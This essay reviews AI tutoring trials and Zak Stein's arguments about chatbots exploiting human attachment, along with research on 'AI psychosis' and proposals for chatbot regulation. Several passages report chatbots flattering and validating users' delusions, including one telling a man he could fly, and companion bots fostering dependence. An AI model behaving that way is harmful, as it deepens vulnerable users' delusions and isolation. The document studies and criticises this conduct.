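*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials in GCSE science, which pupils in England usually take at 16. Pupils who used Medly, an AI tutoring platform, averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the final one. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the Medly group 27.7%, so those who remained in the two groups may not have been comparable.

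Rutt told Stein about Mr. Wistort, his biology teacher and the best teacher he ever had, and wondered whether an AI could give every tenth grader an equivalent. The closest thing to a test of this is *StudentBench* (2026), in which 2,383 students prepared for the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Students gained equally from AI and human tutoring, to within a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI tutors never saw the final test. This is fairly close to an artificial Aristotle, although the AI tutors only matched the human ones.

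Stein could accept that result, since he expected the nanny to do well on short-term measures. Nearly all the students in *StudentBench* had only one session, and one session can't show how years with a machine would affect a child.

When Rutt brought up Mr. Wistort, Stein asked whether technology could produce more teachers like him instead of replacing them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the math platform Eedi tested an approach closer to the one Stein asked about, with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted and could rewrite it before sending. They approved 76.4% of the messages with at most a tiny edit, and the students did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. A tutor who only has to check drafts might be able to help more children at once, and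 an adult would still be responsible for what each child was told.

These trials mostly tested software designed to teach, which students don't always choose. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also includes its own observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared problems that AI could easily solve with problems it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. They concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on math problems and how much they learned from them. Even if a school buys tutoring software that withholds answers, its pupils may still be able to get them from a chatbot on their phones.

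## Emotional attachment to chatbots, 2025 to 2026

Trials of AI tutors measure what students learn, but since 2025 Stein has worried more about the emotional attachments that students and everyone else form to chatbots. He explained this to Rutt in the second half of their May 2025 conversation, and it became the main subject of two interviews in early 2026. *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis* came out on January 21 on Your Undivided Attention, the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit best known for criticizing social media. *How AI Hacks Your Brain's Attachment System (with Zak Stein)* came out on March 5 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

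In psychology, attachment is the emotional bond, first formed with caregivers, that gives a person security and shapes identity. Stein uses "attachment hacking" to describe technology that exploits the need for this bond. He wasn't the first to worry about the problem, which Frazier, Mahari and Patja (2024) discussed in October 2024 in *Robert Mahari on Addictive Intelligence, Digital Attachment Disorders, and Other AI-related Concerns*.

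### How the bond forms

In Stein's account, parents' attention matters to a child partly because the child can tell that busy parents give up something to provide it. As children grow up, they get less attention on demand and learn to live with that. But Stein told Rutt that people never quite stop wanting the unconditional attention of early childhood, and look for it in lovers, teachers and God. A chatbot can provide a good imitation of that attention at any hour.

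The user then bonds with the chatbot. Stein relies on introjection, a psychoanalytic term for taking the people one loves into one's own mind. For example, a boy stops himself from doing something because he can imagine what his father would say. Stein fears that a person attached to a chatbot will introject it in the same way, and that it will come to regulate their conduct and self-esteem.

The last step concerns how people guess what others think. They do this constantly in conversation, and often find out that they guessed wrong. A child, for example, wonders whether his mother is really pleased or only saying so. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, a written account of the January interview, Stein argues that a chatbot has no inner state to be right or wrong about. Someone who talks to one for hours is therefore exercising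 the ability to guess others' thoughts where nothing can correct it. Stein hypothesizes that this ability eventually breaks down, and that this can bring on something like psychosis in people with no history of it.

Stein explains this with mirror neurons, which doesn't strengthen his argument. These cells, first found in monkeys, fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another perform the same action. Neuroscientists dispute how much they contribute to reading other people's minds. The hypothesis doesn't depend on them, but it also has to explain why people can spend weeks imagining the thoughts of characters in novels, who have no inner states either, and stay sane. Stein could answer that fictional characters don't reply to readers and agree with them. In that case, the chatbot's agreement may cause the harm more than its lack of a mind does.

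Rutt objected that a language model does pay attention to him, since it responds to what he says. Stein asked whether Rutt's car was paying attention to him too. Stein thinks attention needs a body and has to be in limited supply. Rutt accepted that current systems don't pay attention, but he didn't accept that machines never could.

He then restated the worry in a way that avoids the question. Suppose a person used to spend a million units of attention a year on other people, and now spends 900,000 of them on an AI. Only 100,000 are left for humans, whatever is going on inside the machine. Rutt called this probably the most important new idea he had heard in the conversation. He admitted knowing little about attachment theory and said at the end that Stein had changed his perspective a bit.

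Rutt's version is better than Stein's, and researchers could check it by finding out what people give up to spend time with chatbots. A teenager who talks to a chatbot instead of seeing friends in the evening loses time with other people, while a widower who does it instead of watching television does not.

Stein also argued that nobody can have a real relationship with a thing that can't make promises. If he promised Rutt a glass of water and never brought it, Rutt would trust him less, whereas a chatbot that gets something wrong has only malfunctioned. If a chatbot lies to a child, it isn't clear who should answer for that. Lawmakers ought to take up that question. As a theory of attachment, though, his argument rules out too much, since babies bond before they understand promises and people love their dogs, which can't make them.

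Stein told Rutt that a baby monkey given a stuffed animal for a mother will die, which he offered as evidence that substitutes do harm. Rutt replied that the stuffed mother is fine but a wire one is fatal. Both were partly misremembering the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys clung to a cloth dummy even when a wire one held the milk. Most of them survived but grew up badly disturbed around other monkeys, which is closer to what Stein fears than death. Harlow also found that surrogate-raised infants did much better if they could play with other young monkeys every day. If children are at all similar, having plenty of friends may greatly reduce the danger to a child with a robot nanny.

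### Teddy bears and bad relationships

Stein distinguishes attachment to chatbots from a child's love for a teddy bear. In the Center for Humane Technology account, he says that a bear never tries to convince a child that it is real, and that a healthy child asked to choose between the bear and mommy will pick mommy. Psychoanalysts call the bear a transitional object, which comforts the child while the mother is away, until the child can do without it. Stein thinks companion chatbots give adults a transitional object again, but one they may never outgrow.

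Unlike a teddy bear, an AI toy can tell a child to do something. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes one that ran low on battery and told a five-year-old to find a charger, and the boy began searching the house.

A therapist who commented on the Center's article thought Stein had missed the main point. The therapist argued that a child with a teddy bear still has a family around them, while an AI companion often takes the family's place. In the therapist's view, AI companions are a symptom of existing loneliness and make it worse. Stein would probably be sympathetic, since he argued in 2020 that schools can't improve until the society around them does. If the therapist is right, rules about chatbot design seem a small remedy.

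Stein compares the capture of attention to substance abuse, and attachment hacking to a bad relationship. Someone who scrolls too much can put the phone away and wait for the craving to pass, but someone attached to a chatbot has to accept that the relationship was an illusion and then grieve for it. So he tells families to stay in touch, avoid ultimatums and slowly point out how the chatbot has been manipulating the person.

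Stephan Taylor, who chairs psychiatry at the University of Michigan, gives similar advice in Gavin's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*. But he adds that in some cases the delusion faded once the person was away from the chatbot or asked a different one. That sounds more like coming off a drug than going through a divorce. Both comparisons may be right, because someone can stop believing that they have discovered the secrets of the universe and still miss the chatbot that told them they had.

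### Why Stein finds "AI psychosis" too narrow

Journalists use the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which people lose touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot. The Center for Humane Technology cites a husband who left his family, and a young man who planned to jump from a 19-story building because ChatGPT had told him he could fly. The center says AI companies treat such cases as rare failures that adjustments will fix, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has called the alarm a "moral panic".

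Stein thinks the label suits the companies because it makes the problem sound rare. He worries more about what he calls subclinical attachment disorders. These are too mild for a diagnosis, but people who have them prefer intimacy with machines to intimacy with friends, partners or parents.

This category could include a lot of harmless behavior, such as telling a chatbot about an embarrassing rash rather than telling one's mother. Stein gave Rutt a more useful test, which is whether a person finds it hard to have meaningful relationships with humans, and whether the technology is making that easier or harder.

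Nobody has good figures for how many people use AI for companionship. The Center for Humane Technology introduces the January episode by calling therapy and companionship the number one use of AI, but Ryan Institute, in a podcast on human relationships with machines, puts the share of American adults who use AI for companionship at 4%. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper in Nature Mental Health, gives a wide range of 2% to 24% for companionship, emotional support and interpersonal advice together.

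Young people may be further along in forming attachments to chatbots. In *Who's Raising Our Children*, Leaver (2026) reports an Australian government survey of 1,950 people aged 10 to 17, in which 54% had used AI for personal or social reasons and around 10% of the teenagers had used a companion app. Most of those who discussed personal issues with AI had first used it for something else, such as homework. This supports Stein's earlier suspicion that an assistant can gradually become a confidant. But none of these figures measures whether young users prefer chatbots to people, which goes well beyond using them for advice.

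### Dozens of cases

Stein's own evidence is a collection of cases. The Center for Humane Technology says he has analyzed "dozens" by reading the conversation transcripts and interviewing people affected. It doesn't give an exact number or explain how the cases were selected.

Transcripts show what the chatbot wrote and when, which an interview months later can't reliably recover, and they can reveal patterns that a company should fix. They can't show how common the harm is, because nobody has counted the people who had similar conversations and were fine. They also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, since some of the users who were harmed may already have been falling ill.

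A collection like this is also likely to contain mainly people whose lives fell apart. Its dozens of cases therefore provide very little evidence for Stein's larger claim, which is about people whose lives haven't fallen apart and who may see nothing wrong.

Stein founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, since renamed a consortium, partly to gather more data. It also aims to inform safer design and policy and to help clinicians recognize and treat these conditions. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group that joined the launch in February, lists the other supporting organizations as the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center, and Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the university, also support it. Anyone over 18 can submit a story anonymously in 10 to 15 minutes,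 for academic research only.

This will produce more cases, but it won't solve the selection problem. The coalition asks for stories from people who have noticed significant changes after prolonged use, so those who noticed nothing have no reason to write. Stein worries most about children, but they can't submit stories themselves, so an adult has to notice the change and report it. The supporters also have a stake in the answer. Fairplay lobbies for chatbot laws, and the Center serves as an expert consultant in lawsuits over suicides linked to AI. That doesn't make them wrong, but a survey of randomly chosen users, repeated over several years, would persuade more people than more submitted stories would.

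### What clinicians and researchers have found

Psychiatrists have documented at least one case of the kind Stein describes. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. She believed that her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind a digital version of himself, and the chatbot reassured her. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, reports that she had barely slept for several days. Sleeplessness can bring on psychosis on its own, and Pierre's team consider it unclear how often chatbots cause new illness and how often they worsen existing illness.

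In the Nature Mental Health paper, Dohnány and colleagues propose an alternative to Stein's mechanism that starts with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people give high ratings to answers that agree with them. A user with a paranoid idea gets some validation and states the idea more strongly. The chatbot adapts to the conversation so far and validates the stronger version. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

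The researchers tested the loop by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a worried employee whose colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch, while another copy played the chatbot. Over 300 simulated conversations, paranoia on each side predicted more paranoia in the other's next message. No humans took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The experiment shows that the loop can occur, but the researchers don't know how common it is, and they call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

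They agree with Stein that the sense of a personal relationship matters, and two of them have seen similar patterns in their own patients. But they expect the greatest risk among people who are already vulnerable, with subtler effects on everyone else. They also cite a finding from a general-knowledge task that fits his view less well. People's beliefs shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and seeing it as conscious mattered less. If that holds for personal beliefs, a machine with no personality could still mislead people badly.

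Stein told Rutt that OpenAI's own research with MIT had linked long use to loneliness, and compared this to a tobacco company admitting that its product causes cancer. Dohnány and colleagues describe the same work more cautiously. Heavy use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, but a subset of the most isolated participants drove the result. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Stein believes that loneliness and heavy use worsen each other, and he may well be right, but his tobacco comparison goes far beyond what the studies found.

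### A parent or ChatGPT

The closest thing to a direct test in children comes from Uppsala University in Sweden. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two co-authors published the experiment in September in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it. The researchers gave 70 children, aged six and eight, 21 questions. For each one, the child could ask either a parent, who was on the phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT, which spoke in a lively voice on an iPad. Only the one the child picked would reply.

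Seven of the questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The other seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. On average, children of both ages took about five of the seven questions about people to ChatGPT, and slightly fewer of the factual ones. They mostly chose the parent for questions about themselves, and the eight-year-olds did so more often than the six-year-olds.

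Most of the children (82%) said the AI could make mistakes. One said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

This result is more relevant to Stein's older idea of teacherly authority than to attachment, because the study tested whom children chose to ask, not whom they wanted when they were upset. Still, six-year-olds treated a chatbot as an authority on other people, and Stein thinks explaining other people is a large part of an elder's role. The children had just spent five minutes chatting with ChatGPT, which had their names and interests, so novelty may have made them favor it. All of them came from one Swedish university city.

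Other studies suggest that children turn to devices without being especially fond of them. By age seven, children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a teacher, parent or friend, according to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026). In *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, more children chose platforms than humans, but those who chose a human rated their source as more trustworthy and expected to enjoy learning more. Children may choose devices because they answer quickly, which doesn't necessarily mean they are attached to them. But a habit of asking a device first would still leave fewer conversations with parents, which was Rutt's point about attention.

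### Counterfeit people and boring machines

Rutt brought up a proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's May 2023 Atlantic essay on "counterfeit people". As Rutt described it, passing off an AI as a person would be a crime punishable by prison. Rutt imagined a reminder every ten minutes that the user was talking to a bunch of silicon, like the warnings on cigarette packs.

Stein liked Dennett's law but wanted to go further, and his own theory explains why. The law deals with people who don't know they are talking to a machine, but Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was and still wanted privacy with it. Stein therefore wants to change how chatbots are designed. He thinks they shouldn't use the first person or hold personal conversations, and that they should step in when a user starts to get attached. Where a product has to seem human, perhaps for entertainment, he wants age limits,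 because small children can't tell it from a person.

Rutt thought it hopeless to ask companies to give up language as an interface now that computers had mastered it. Stein replied that he would keep the language and drop only the imitation of a person. This is possible, though a machine that converses fluently will seem like a person to many people, whatever pronouns it uses. Companies also have little reason to try because, as Stein said, human-like products keep users coming back.

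His second rule is that a chatbot should be "non-oracular", meaning that it sticks to one subject and doesn't present itself as knowing everything. A math tutor would teach math and decline to discuss a child's friendships. In the Uppsala experiment, such a chatbot would have referred the children to their parents for seven of the questions. This rule looks more promising than the ban on "I" because it would keep conversations from drifting from homework to personal advice, and it addresses the finding that people defer to machines that seem intelligent.

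In January 2026 Stein added that machines should be boring by design and never more engaging than real people. He said they should also leave praise to humans. If a pupil was doing brilliantly, a tutoring program would tell the teacher, who would tell the pupil. Therapy software should rely on exercises and scripts and not simulate affection.

The main argument against strict limits is that some people benefit from what Stein wants to remove. Dohnány and colleagues cite users who report feeling happier and even having fewer suicidal thoughts, at a time when patients wait a long time for a human therapist. Stein told Rutt to let adults do what they want, but a boring machine with a list of breathing exercises may not comfort someone who has nobody to talk to late at night. He would presumably reply that a chatbot's comfort keeps people from finding somebody, which is plausible in some cases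 but cruel to people it doesn't fit.

Rutt pressed the same point about children, asking whether a well-designed artificial parent might be better than the bad parents many children have. Stein called it an unfortunate question to have to answer, and blamed social media for much of the crisis in parenting. As in 2024, he had no direct answer for children who already have bad parents. Rutt replied on Stein's behalf that such children would also be the most vulnerable to a badly designed machine.

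Legislators have started to regulate chatbots without waiting for better evidence. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* counts around 100 chatbot bills in American states in 2026, 16 of which became law. Agnew, Moore and colleagues, who study AI and mental health, want the law to treat therapeutic products separately from general-purpose chatbots and to give outside auditors access to the models.

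Stein's most practical proposal may be a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to act in a client's interest. He pointed out that Facebook had secretly experimented on its users' moods, and asked what would stop an AI company from doing the same to pupils who trusted it as a tutor. The effects Facebook found were tiny, but the users had no say. A fiduciary duty would forbid such experiments even if Stein is wrong about attachment. The law would have to define who the client is, since a school or a parent usually pays for the tutor, and what they want from it may not be good for the child.
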